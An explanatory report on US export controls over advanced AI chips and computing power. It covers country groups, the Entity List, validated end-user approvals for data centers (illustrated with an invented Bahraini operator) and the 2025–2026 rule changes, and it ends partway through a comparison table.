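# Trusted-customer designations: who may obtain AI chips, models and computing power

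## What is a trusted-customer designation?

A trusted-customer designation is a decision that a named customer, or a class of customers, may or may not obtain a controlled item or service. In artificial intelligence (AI), the item or service is usually an advanced chip, computing time in a data center full of such chips, or a model that its developer does not offer to everyone. Both governments and companies make these decisions. An approved customer can usually buy with little further paperwork. A customer without approval may have to wait for permission for each sale, or may get nothing.

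Most of the vocabulary comes from export control law, which restricts what leaves a country and who ends up with it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls civilian and "dual-use" goods (those with both civil and military uses) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

AI is a highly dual-use technology. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) lists remote patient monitoring and tutoring in regions short of teachers among AI's benefits. The dangers it lists include mass surveillance, faster military planning, and help with cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same chips can support all of these uses, so a customs officer cannot tell what an AI chip is for by inspecting it, as they could with a torpedo, and has to ask who ordered it.

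A government could refuse sales to a whole country instead of judging individual customers, but that has drawbacks. When BIS took comments on its first AI chip controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that broad restrictions would hurt American industry and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. Another commenter expected smaller companies to "over-comply", turning away lawful business because they could not follow the rules. In its reply, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the controls, but it simplified them. It shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage. BIS (2026) describes its job as running an effective export control system and also promoting American technology leadership, two aims that can conflict. Sorting customers is a compromise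 between them, and it depends on how much the government and the seller can find out about each customer.

### Exports, licenses and knowledge

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the agency may regulate exports and later movements of goods abroad, and may keep a list of foreign persons and end uses it determines to threaten national security and foreign policy. It may also change the rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, as it did with the chip controls of October 2022. BIS later defended that decision by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

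The regulations cover more than goods leaving the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the agency has jurisdiction over every item in the United States, with some exclusions such as published information, over American-made items wherever they are, and over foreign goods with enough controlled American content. The usual cutoff is more than 25% of the value, or more than 10% for goods going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, and for some goods any amount is enough. Certain foreign goods are covered even without American parts because they are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, so American law can apply to a chip made in a foreign factory. The seller of an item under BIS's jurisdiction has to check whether the sale needs permission, but not every sale does.

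Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Thailand, that is a reexport, a move from one foreign country to another. If the Thai owner then sells it to another company in Thailand, the sale is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Putting the server to a new use is also an in-country transfer, even if it stays in the same rack.

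A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. Letting a foreign engineer study equipment, or talking with them, can be a release if it reveals controlled technology. Although nothing is shipped, the law treats the release as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

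BIS's *Part 772* defines a license as the agency's authority for an export, reexport or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets anyone who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. When a seller does have to apply, BIS has often stated in advance whether it will review the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. Before denying an application, BIS sends the applicant a letter giving its reason. It then denies the application 45 days after the letter's date unless the applicant gives an answer that BIS accepts.

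Several controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of some fact, such as who will use the chips. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true, and BIS can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. Deliberately not asking where the goods are going can therefore be evidence of knowledge. The standard makes sellers do part of the work of screening customers. To help them, BIS publishes "red flags", signs that a transaction needs a closer look, and it added five in October 2023.

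### How BIS identifies an AI chip

Every entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter A marks equipment, assemblies and components. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips and, in one paragraph, the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Some equipment with advanced chips belongs under another entry, for instance because of its encryption functions. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries to cover such equipment.

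The regulations measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. If the same chip performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000, so halving the precision to double the speed doesn't change the measure. For a shipment of many chips, license applicants must sum the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to the text of the EAR reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that carries customs regulations. A thousand of these chips would have a total TPP of 16 million.

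### Country groups and the controls of 2022 and 2023

Whether a chip needs a license depends first on its destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. According to BIS, Group A includes members of the international export control regimes and other countries eligible for a favorable license exception. Group B countries qualify for several exceptions and face relatively lenient review. Group D includes countries that raise particular concerns, and Group E includes state supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral American embargo.

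Group D has five columns, and a country can be in more than one. Chip controls mostly use D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). The other two columns concern nuclear weapons and chemical and biological weapons. BIS can move a country by rule, as BIS (2019) did when it moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1 through D:4. It has less freedom with D:5, which follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* states that the State Department's list prevails if the two differ. China is in D:5, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5".

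The groups are not a single ladder of trust. Israel and Taiwan, for example, appear in both Group A and Group D.

The chip controls, which targeted China, began on October 7, 2022. BIS created new entries for advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, and it restricted supplies for supercomputers and for the production of advanced chips. A year later, BIS rewrote entry 3A090 and extended the advanced-chip controls to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in subgroups A:5 or A:6. License applications for Macau and D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other countries had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review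 for certain chips going to China and Macau.

### Four ways to designate a customer

The crudest designation is by country, which treats everyone at a destination the same, whatever their record. Since November 19, 2026, for example, a company shipping advanced chips to Thailand has needed a license unless the buyer belongs to an American-headquartered group, because BIS, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), judged the risk of diversion there too high. Diversion means that goods reach an unauthorized user or are put to an unauthorized use. The destination country is easy to check because it is on the shipping label, but it gives little information about the buyer.

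Designation by head office depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. For example, if a German company and a subsidiary with an ultimate parent in Beijing each own a data center in Frankfurt, only the subsidiary needs a license for advanced chips. This prevents companies from avoiding a country control by opening an office elsewhere. It also requires the seller to trace ownership, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

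BIS can also designate an organization by name, mainly through the Entity List, a published list of organizations to which exports need a license that BIS often refuses. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides who goes on it. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the listing also covered products made abroad with American technology, so chip factories needed a BIS license to send those companies the chips they had ordered.

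Restricted-party lists identify companies by name, but a company can change its name or set up a new company. In September 2025 BIS tried to deal with this by extending its list-based restrictions to affiliates of listed organizations. It suspended the extension two months later and has since prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, according to the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, the restrictions apply only to listed entities and addresses. An unlisted subsidiary may therefore be able to buy what its parent cannot, unless the seller knows that the goods will go on to the parent or another control applies. One such control, the head-office test, often applies to advanced chips, so the gap is narrower for them than for other goods.

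The most specific designation applies to a verified person or project. For example, a foreign company that lawfully holds controlled American technology may want to show it to an employee from a third country, which would ordinarily count as a reexport to that country. One way BIS allows the company to do this without a separate license is by vetting the employee. The company must have effective procedures against diversion, have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries. It must keep the screening records for five years or for the duration of the employment, whichever is longer, and BIS may ask to see them. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee, but substantive contacts create a presumption of risk that only BIS can set aside.

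Project approval is similar, but the permission applies to a particular facility or use. The two approaches can also be combined. The January 2026 rule on chips for China and Macau, as published in the Federal Register, includes a condition that the buyer screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

### Approved lists, barred lists and private letters

The Entity List names companies that are barred, so if BIS leaves a dangerous company off, that company can keep buying anything that doesn't need a license for other reasons. A list of approved customers applies where a license is already required and lifts that requirement for a few companies. An omission from this list delays a harmless company but gives a dangerous one no new access.

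The main American example of an approved list is the validated end-user list, which names foreign companies that BIS has cleared in advance to receive specified items without a separate license for each shipment. Under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a company that is refused this status faces no new license requirement as a result and can still seek ordinary licenses. The lawyers Friedman and O'Casey (2024) reported in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List and removed three from the validated end-user list on the same day in December 2024. The 140 became subject to new license requirements, while the three lost only their advance clearance.

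Sometimes a country designation includes a list of approved organizations. The United Arab Emirates is in Group A, but BIS limits one license exception there to approved organizations, whose names it publishes.

Sellers can check a customer against a public list before taking an order, but BIS also acts by private letter. In an "is-informed" letter, it tells one company that a particular export needs a license. BIS does not issue a general rule in these cases, so the company's competitors may not know that the restriction exists. BIS also sends each new validated end user a letter listing the items it may obtain and the conditions, then adds its name to the published list.

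Ordinary licensing decisions are mostly not public. One commenter on the 2022 controls asked that any licensing data BIS released include applications that were pending, facing refusal or approved with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that, with limited exceptions for congressional committees, the law requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless release is in the national interest. Anyone can look up whether a company is on the Entity List, but outsiders usually cannot find out whether that company applied for a license last year or what BIS decided.

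## How does a company become a validated end user?

BIS introduced validated end user (VEU) status, a form of advance clearance, in 2007 for companies in China and India. On October 2, 2024, it added a version for data centers, Data Center VEU, and named the older version General VEU. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade newsletter, reported that BIS would approve data center operators only after a "thorough" review. This section describes the steps in the October 2024 rule, which BIS changed three months later.

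General VEU covers only China and India. Approved companies in China may use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes. Data Center VEU is open to any destination where advanced chips need a license, except the countries in D:5, which include China. A factory in China could therefore qualify to receive chipmaking equipment, but a data center there could not receive chips this way. Under the October 2024 wording, a data center in Macau, which is outside D:5, could have applied, although it is hard to imagine BIS approving one.

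An approved data center can receive almost anything on the Commerce Control List that requires a license and that it needs for its work, including chips, servers and networking equipment. The exceptions are "600 series" items, which are mostly military, and items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

Pearl Compute, an invented company, wants to install 10,000 advanced chips in a data center in Bahrain. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Bahrain among the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, so the chips need a license. Pearl rents computing time to a hospital group, a university, two banks and a video game studio whose parent company is in Shenzhen. It expects to buy hardware several times a year and would rather go through one long review than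 wait for a license each time.

### The application

Pearl applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, the procedure exporters normally use to get a written answer about how the regulations apply to them. Pearl or its server supplier can file the request, which must list by classification number every item Pearl wants to receive. If Pearl forgets to list a type of networking equipment, any approval will not cover it, and the committee will have to vote again to add it.

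Under BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization*, every applicant, whether a factory or a data center, must list all the names it does business under and the addresses where it will use the goods. It must also describe its ownership and its record-keeping system. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement accepting the program's restrictions and agreeing to visits by American officials.

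A data center has to supply much more information. According to the rule in the Federal Register, Pearl must list its current and potential customers unless a law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Promising a bank confidentiality might not be enough to keep its name off the list. Pearl must also describe any business or corporate ties to organizations on several American restricted-party lists, including BIS's Entity List and Military End-User List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions. The game studio is on none of these lists, but BIS will still see its name and can look up its parent.

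Pearl also describes the physical security at each site, including guards, locks and monitoring, and its rules on which employees can enter the building or log in to its systems. Its information security plan has to cover logging, staff vetting, incident reporting and compliance with relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that publishes technical standards. Because Pearl rents out its machines, it must explain how it sets up accounts and checks its tenants' identities.

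One part of this plan, the technology control plan, describes how much computing power each end use requires. Suppose Pearl writes that the hospital group needs 500 chips to analyze scans. If the hospital's account later runs 6,000 chips around the clock, BIS can compare that use with Pearl's estimate. But the comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and Pearl has a reason to estimate high.

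Pearl also has to describe its network, its service providers and its plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain. Applicants can easily fail this part. For example, if Pearl bought its routers from a company that is now on the Entity List, it may have to replace them before the committee will trust it with advanced chips. Finally, Pearl has to describe its export control training and compliance procedures.

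BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, which suggests it had a small group of large operators in mind. It counted them under an existing paperwork category that covers many kinds of filing and assumes an average of 29.4 minutes per submission. Few data center operators could assemble a customer list, a network plan and a cybersecurity plan that quickly, so the average is not a reliable estimate of how long an application takes.

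Everything in the request counts as a "continuing representation", meaning Pearl is vouching for it for as long as the request or the approval lasts. If Pearl signs a large new customer or sells a stake to an investor while BIS is reviewing the request, and the change is material, it has to tell BIS promptly.

### Assurances from the host government

Pearl cannot complete the process alone, because BIS expects Bahrain's government to approach the Commerce and State Departments itself. The reviewing departments consider whether that government has assured the United States that the technology will be used safely and securely. They also consider Bahrain's own export controls and its support for the international export control regimes.

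A company with excellent security could therefore fail because its government doesn't want to make promises to Washington, or because American officials don't believe the promises. Pearl can lobby its ministry but can't sign for it. BIS did not publish a standard form for the assurances or say what they must contain, so American negotiators can ask for different things in different countries, but applicants have a harder time predicting how long this step will take.

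### The committee's vote

The End-User Review Committee (ERC), the four-department committee that handles the Entity List, also decides on validated end users. Commerce chairs it, and other agencies can join when appropriate. Under BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, all members must agree before a company becomes a validated end user or gets new items added to its approval. Removing a company or an item takes only a majority. Defense alone could therefore keep Pearl from getting the status, but couldn't end it once Pearl had it.

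The voting rules for the Entity List are the reverse, since a majority can add a company but all members must agree to remove one. Both sets of rules make it harder to extend trust than to withdraw it. They also give each department a veto over new approvals, which matters because Commerce promotes exports as well as restricting them, while Defense has no comparable duty to help American companies sell chips.

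The committee has 30 calendar days to decide from the day BIS circulates the complete application to all the member agencies. The count pauses whenever the committee is waiting for more information. If BIS circulates Pearl's application on March 1, the deadline is March 31. If the committee then asks about the game studio on March 11 and Pearl replies on April 20, the committee still has 20 days left, so the deadline moves to May 10. BIS checks whether the application is complete before the 30 days begin, and the talks with Bahrain may also take place before then.

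A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior body that also settles disputes over ordinary licenses. The applicant has no such right under the committee's procedures.

BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists the factors the committee considers, including the applicant's past compliance with American export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, its plans for future technology, and its relationships with American and foreign companies. The committee also decides whether it needs to inspect the site before voting. None of the factors has a weight or a passing score, and the committee can consider unlisted ones. This lets the departments take account of a worrying customer of the operator who fits none of the categories written in 2024. It also means that meeting every published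 requirement does not guarantee Pearl's approval.

If the committee refuses, Pearl goes back to relying on ordinary licenses. It has also lost time and some privacy, because four departments have seen its customer list and network plan.

### The approval letter and the published list

If every member agrees, BIS sends Pearl an approval letter with conditions tailored to the risks of the case. BIS's examples include keeping out anyone who works for an organization or country of concern, not supplying those organizations or countries with computing power above "prohibited thresholds", and admitting American inspectors. BIS gave no figure for the thresholds in the rule.

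That last condition gave BIS a power it otherwise lacked in 2024. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American export controls did not then stop a foreign data center from renting computing power to customers in countries that could not buy the chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Through a VEU letter, BIS could make limits on remote customers a condition of fast access to chips. The November 2026 rule now restricts some of this business directly.

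The condition could also cause Pearl's application to fail. Suppose its letter forbids it to rent more than a small amount of computing power to companies with parents in China. If the game studio brings in a third of Pearl's revenue, Pearl has to either give up that customer or go without the chips.

Entries on the published list can be narrow. In October 2024 the entry for Boeing Tianjin Composites, which makes aircraft parts in China, covered machine tools only if they were no more accurate than 13 microns. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, had different items approved for different addresses. Suppliers can see from an entry exactly what they may ship and where, but the full letter is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which conditions a listed company accepted.

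### After approval

Before shipping, Pearl's supplier must still get a signed certification from Pearl stating how it will use the goods and that it will follow the program's rules. A supplier that ships without this certification has not met the terms of the authorization and may have made an unlicensed export, even though Pearl is on the list. The supplier and Pearl must also agree in advance on how soon the supplier will notify Pearl of each shipment. The written notice lists the goods and their classification numbers and identifies them as VEU goods, so Pearl can tell which servers in its building are subject to conditions.

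Pearl may use the chips only at its own facility in an approved location. It can move them to another of its sites if that site is approved too. It can't lend a rack to a local university, because Data Center VEU does not allow transfers to anyone else within the country. General VEU does allow in-country transfers if the recipient is also a validated end user. Under either version, a company needs separate permission to send the goods to another country.

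Pearl reports to BIS twice a year, by July 15 for January through June and by January 15 for July through December. It gives its inventory of VEU goods, with the date each arrived and who received it, explains how it is using its computing power, and lists its current customers and their use. Companies that reexport goods to Pearl under the program also report twice a year, giving quantities and values.

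The two sets of reports let BIS compare the number of chips sent with the number received. If a reexporter reports sending 4,000 chips to Pearl and Pearl reports receiving 3,600, BIS knows to ask about the other 400. For chips shipped directly from the United States, BIS would need the supplier's export records to make the comparison. General VEU requires only annual reports from reexporters and does not require the factory to report regularly on how it uses the goods.

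It is easier to count chips than to check what they are used for. An inspector can compare serial numbers in the racks with the inventory. But a tenant who rents 500 chips for "medical imaging" may be doing something else, and Pearl may not know. BIS periodically reviews program records and can inspect them on site, but the rule sets no minimum number of visits.

If BIS stops requiring a license for a type of chip in Bahrain, Pearl no longer has to meet the VEU conditions on the chips of that type it already has. It remains responsible for earlier violations, and BIS can still review the old records.

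### Losing the status

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status in whole or in part, so Pearl might lose one item or one site and keep the rest. The section of the regulations that governs the program lists no grounds for revocation and provides no notice period or right to a hearing, though a company might be able to contest the decision elsewhere.

Pearl could lose its status if it fails to report a new investor, refuses an inspection or lets the game studio exceed its limit. Even if it follows every rule, it could lose the status because the US government changes its policy toward Bahrain or decides the program should no longer cover this kind of facility.

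Revocation stops new shipments under the program, but the 10,000 chips are still in Bahrain, and the VEU regulations contain no procedure for getting them back. An operator that already has all the chips it needs therefore has less to lose from revocation than one that wants to keep buying, although it can still face penalties for breaking the rules.

### The first validated end users and the warnings of 2008

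The program began in June 2007 with China, and BIS added India that October. It was meant to speed up civilian trade with companies BIS had checked, so that licensing officers could focus on less familiar buyers. BIS approved the first five companies, all in China, on October 19, 2007. They included Applied Materials' Chinese operation and the Boeing venture in Tianjin, both of which were still on the list BIS republished in the Federal Register 17 years later.

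The first five validated end users soon attracted criticism. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group, examined their ownership and warned in a January 2008 report, *In China We Trust?*, that two had close ties to China's military industry. One was the Boeing venture, part-owned by a Chinese state company that also built military aircraft. The other was the chipmaker Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. Commerce officials defended the choices and pointed out that several departments had vetted the companies.

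The Wisconsin Project's evidence was about ownership and did not show that either company had diverted anything. Still, an ownership link is a reasonable concern when an approved company can receive goods for years without another license review.

In September 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether Commerce could ensure that chipmaking equipment sent to China under the program was used as intended. Validated end users had agreed to on-site reviews, but American officials also needed the Chinese government's cooperation to be sure of visiting a factory, and Commerce had no agreement with that government about reviews under this program. GAO recommended suspending the program for China until the two governments had an agreement. Commerce opposed a suspension. In January 2009, the two governments agreed on procedures for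 the visits.

BIS seems to have partly accounted for both problems when it designed Data Center VEU, since it asks applicants about their ties to listed organizations and seeks assurances from the host government before approval. BIS still depends on foreign governments to let its officials in.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was another of the first five validated end users in 2007. In December 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List, citing its ties to China's military industry. The committee may have been right in 2007, since SMIC, China's technology policy and American views of both had all changed in the 13 years between. But when an approval has no expiry date, the committee has to notice such changes and act on them.

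### The foreign chip plants in China

By the 2020s the most valuable General VEU approvals belonged to foreign companies making chips in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory chip makers, had built major plants there before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The plants needed a steady supply of American tools and spare parts. Cutting it off would have hurt companies from an allied country, so in October 2023 BIS widened their VEU approvals to let the supply continue.

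Less than two years later, in late August 2025, BIS announced a final rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, that withdrew the approvals of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel's former plant in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought. The change took effect on December 31, 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs, said the American government had told it that its Nanjing plant would lose VEU status on the same day.

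BIS's stated reason was fairness to American companies. It called the approvals a loophole and noted that no American-owned chip plant had the same privilege. It did not accuse the plants of diverting equipment or violating the conditions of their approvals. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

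Ordinary licenses could not easily replace the validated end user status the companies lost, because a modern chip plant uses thousands of different parts and a missing one can stop a production line. The government estimated that the change would lead to about 1,000 extra license applications a year. At the end of December 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licenses to bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants in 2026, and TSMC announced a similar license for Nanjing at the start of January.

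An annual license spares a plant from applying for every spare part, but BIS must decide each year whether to grant a new one. It can use that decision to slow an upgrade or to press the company or its government on other issues. The first licenses were for 2026, so in early December the plants were weeks from needing new ones for 2027.

One argument for the change is that an open-ended approval lets a plant in China become more advanced over time with American equipment, and BIS may find it hard to intervene once the machines are there. The drawback is that a company can now meet every condition and still lose the status. Someone in Pearl's position has to decide how much to spend on seeking an approval that a majority of the committee can withdraw for reasons unrelated to Pearl.

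### Universal and national validated end users

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS split Data Center VEU into two kinds as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models.

A universal validated end user (VEU) could build data centers in many countries with one approval. A company could apply only if it and its ultimate parent were based in the United States or one of 18 close allies. BIS expected the applicants to be mostly the large cloud companies. Its guidelines barred an American universal VEU from putting more than 50% of its total AI computing power outside the United States. At least 75% had to be in the United States and the allied countries together, and no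 single country outside that group could have more than 7%.

Under these caps, an American company with a million identical chips could put at most 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there. To put 100,000 chips in Bahrain, a company would need at least about 1.43 million in total, because no more than 7% of its chips could be there. The caps therefore encouraged companies that wanted to expand abroad to build more in the United States.

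A national validated end user needed a separate approval for each country. Companies based anywhere outside Macau and D:5 could apply, so Pearl was eligible for this kind. The limit on chips was an amount instead of a percentage, and it rose over time. The Biden administration put it at the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, which is a total processing performance of about 5.1 billion if each chip has a performance of 16,000. Pearl's 10,000 chips would have used about 3% of the allowance.

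Both kinds had to meet new vetting standards. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required a credible plan to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or a track record of meeting them. BIS also required a credible plan or record for complying with American export law and respecting human rights. A new operator could qualify with only a plan, which would have made the program more open to newcomers but gave the committee less evidence to judge them by.

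BIS also restricted what the data centers could do with the chips. Without its permission, an approved company could not train the most advanced controlled models outside the United States and its allies, or rent out computing power for such training to companies based outside those countries. It could adapt an existing model (fine-tuning) if this used no more than 25% as many operations as the original training. These limits went well beyond the program's main concern when it began in 2007, which was that equipment such as machine tools might go to the wrong factory.

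Companies were due to comply with most of the rule creating the new categories from May 15, 2025, though Trade Compliance Resource Hub noted that some of the VEU security requirements would not apply until January 2026. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as the GAO recounts in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

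But BIS did not remove the text from the regulations. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed detailed guidelines for data center VEUs, a status that was part of a rule BIS had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster describes the law in this period as unclear because companies could not be sure which parts of the rule were still valid.

### What remains of Data Center VEU

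BIS formally rescinded the regulations implementing the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and said it had never enforced them. The universal and national categories had no legal basis other than that rule, so they presumably ended with it.

The status of the original Data Center VEU is less certain. BIS created it in a separate rule three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding the later rule does not by itself abolish it. In the November 2026 rule, BIS amended the part of the regulations that contains the VEU program but did not mention validated end users in its summary of the changes. The most natural reading is that the rescission returns the program to roughly its October 2024 form. An applicant would want BIS to confirm this before preparing a customer list and asking its government for assurances.

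If the October 2024 wording does apply, the program covers more places than it used to. BIS defined the eligible destinations as those where advanced chips need a license, except those in Country Group D:5. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would therefore have become eligible when BIS imposed license requirements on them in November 2026. Many of their data center operators could previously buy chips without a license and would now have a reason to apply.

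No data center is publicly known to have been approved under the data center version of VEU. The law firm Nixon Peabody reported in *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that BIS had not yet listed any, but the program was then in its first month. There is therefore no public evidence of how well the detailed procedure for vetting customers, computing use and foreign governments works. General VEU has operated for much longer, but mostly for factories in China, where inspectors look for machines and materials and do not have to work out what a remote customer is computing.

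## How do a buyer's country and head office affect what it can buy?

Few buyers of advanced chips are validated end users, so most sales fall under the ordinary license rules. The seller has to find out where the chips will go and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its head office. Either location can be enough to require a license.

### Country groups and the head-office test

Sending advanced chips to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 still requires a license. BIS introduced this requirement in October 2023, in a set of rules that it said would close loopholes in the previous year's controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The AI Diffusion Rule formally replaced the requirement in January 2025, and the November 2026 rule restored it. Pearl Compute, the invented operator in Bahrain, therefore needs a license for its chips, though its application starts with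 a presumption of approval.

The head-office test applies at every destination, so a Dutch data center company needs a license if its ultimate parent is a retail group in Hangzhou, China.

The head-office test is harder to apply when ownership is shared. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a French data center company and a French family owns the rest, the ultimate parent isn't Chinese, and the stake alone does not appear to trigger the test. The seller should still find out about the stake. Under its new control on data centers that serve Chinese customers, BIS requires chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

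A company can also move its head office. If the Hangzhou group moved its management and its ultimate parent to Singapore, it might pass the test. Until November 2026, neither its head office nor the country receiving the chips would then have triggered a license requirement for its Singapore data center.

### Five more countries

Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have also needed a license to be shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within any of them. None of the five is under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

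That phrase comes from the rule's summary. In the background section, BIS describes the risk in the same five countries as "unacceptable". These are different standards. Roughly half of all countries could have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, while calling a risk unacceptable implies that officials weighed it against the benefits of trade and judged it too great. A government seeking removal from the list would want to know which standard it has to meet.

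The rule rarely refers to artificial intelligence because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directed agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips.

The requirement took effect on the day of publication. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit, which ends in the second half of December. Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licenses, but in BIS's text the 90 days are for data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and want to continue. A Malaysian company whose order was still in its supplier's warehouse on November 19 shouldn't count on having 90 days to get a license.

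BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", so it is in force while the agency takes comments, until January 19, 2027. According to the agency's press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. BIS gave no reason for this arrangement. The arrangement matters to companies and foreign governments that want to change the rule, because the officials who read their comments may not be the ones who chose the five countries.

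The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, neither of whom can veto the decision. Approving a single validated end user is much harder because four departments must agree. The Secretary can therefore act quickly if smugglers move from Malaysia to a neighboring country, but a data center operator in, say, the Philippines has to consider that its chips may start to need a license before its building is finished.

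BIS also threatens governments directly. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS will consider restricting imports from it, imposing new license requirements, moving it to a less favorable country group, and adding the foreign persons involved to the Entity List. Because of the import restrictions, a country like Malaysia could put its other exports to the United States at risk if it polices its data centers badly.

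### The exclusion for American companies

Companies are exempt from the new requirement in the five countries if they or their ultimate parent have their head office in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers a sale if either the ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods abroad) or the end user meets this test. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company therefore qualifies, regardless of its employees' nationality.

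The exclusion applies only if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. An American company's site in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centers, therefore depends on its supplier to meet the reporting requirements. If the supplier doesn't, the shipment needs a license. Under the exclusion, BIS can't refuse these sales in advance, but it gets a record of them, which it can use later to ask an American company where its chips are.

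The exclusion does not cover countries under the older requirement, so an American company with a site in Bahrain still needs a license for advanced chips there.

The table shows how the rules apply to five buyers. It assumes that none is on a restricted-party list, that no license exception is available, and that none of the data centers rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that can require a license wherever the data center is.

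| Buyer | Destination | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company | Johor, Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November 2026 |
| American cloud company's subsidiary | Johor, Malaysia | No, if the seller meets the reporting requirements | Exclusion for US-headquartered groups |
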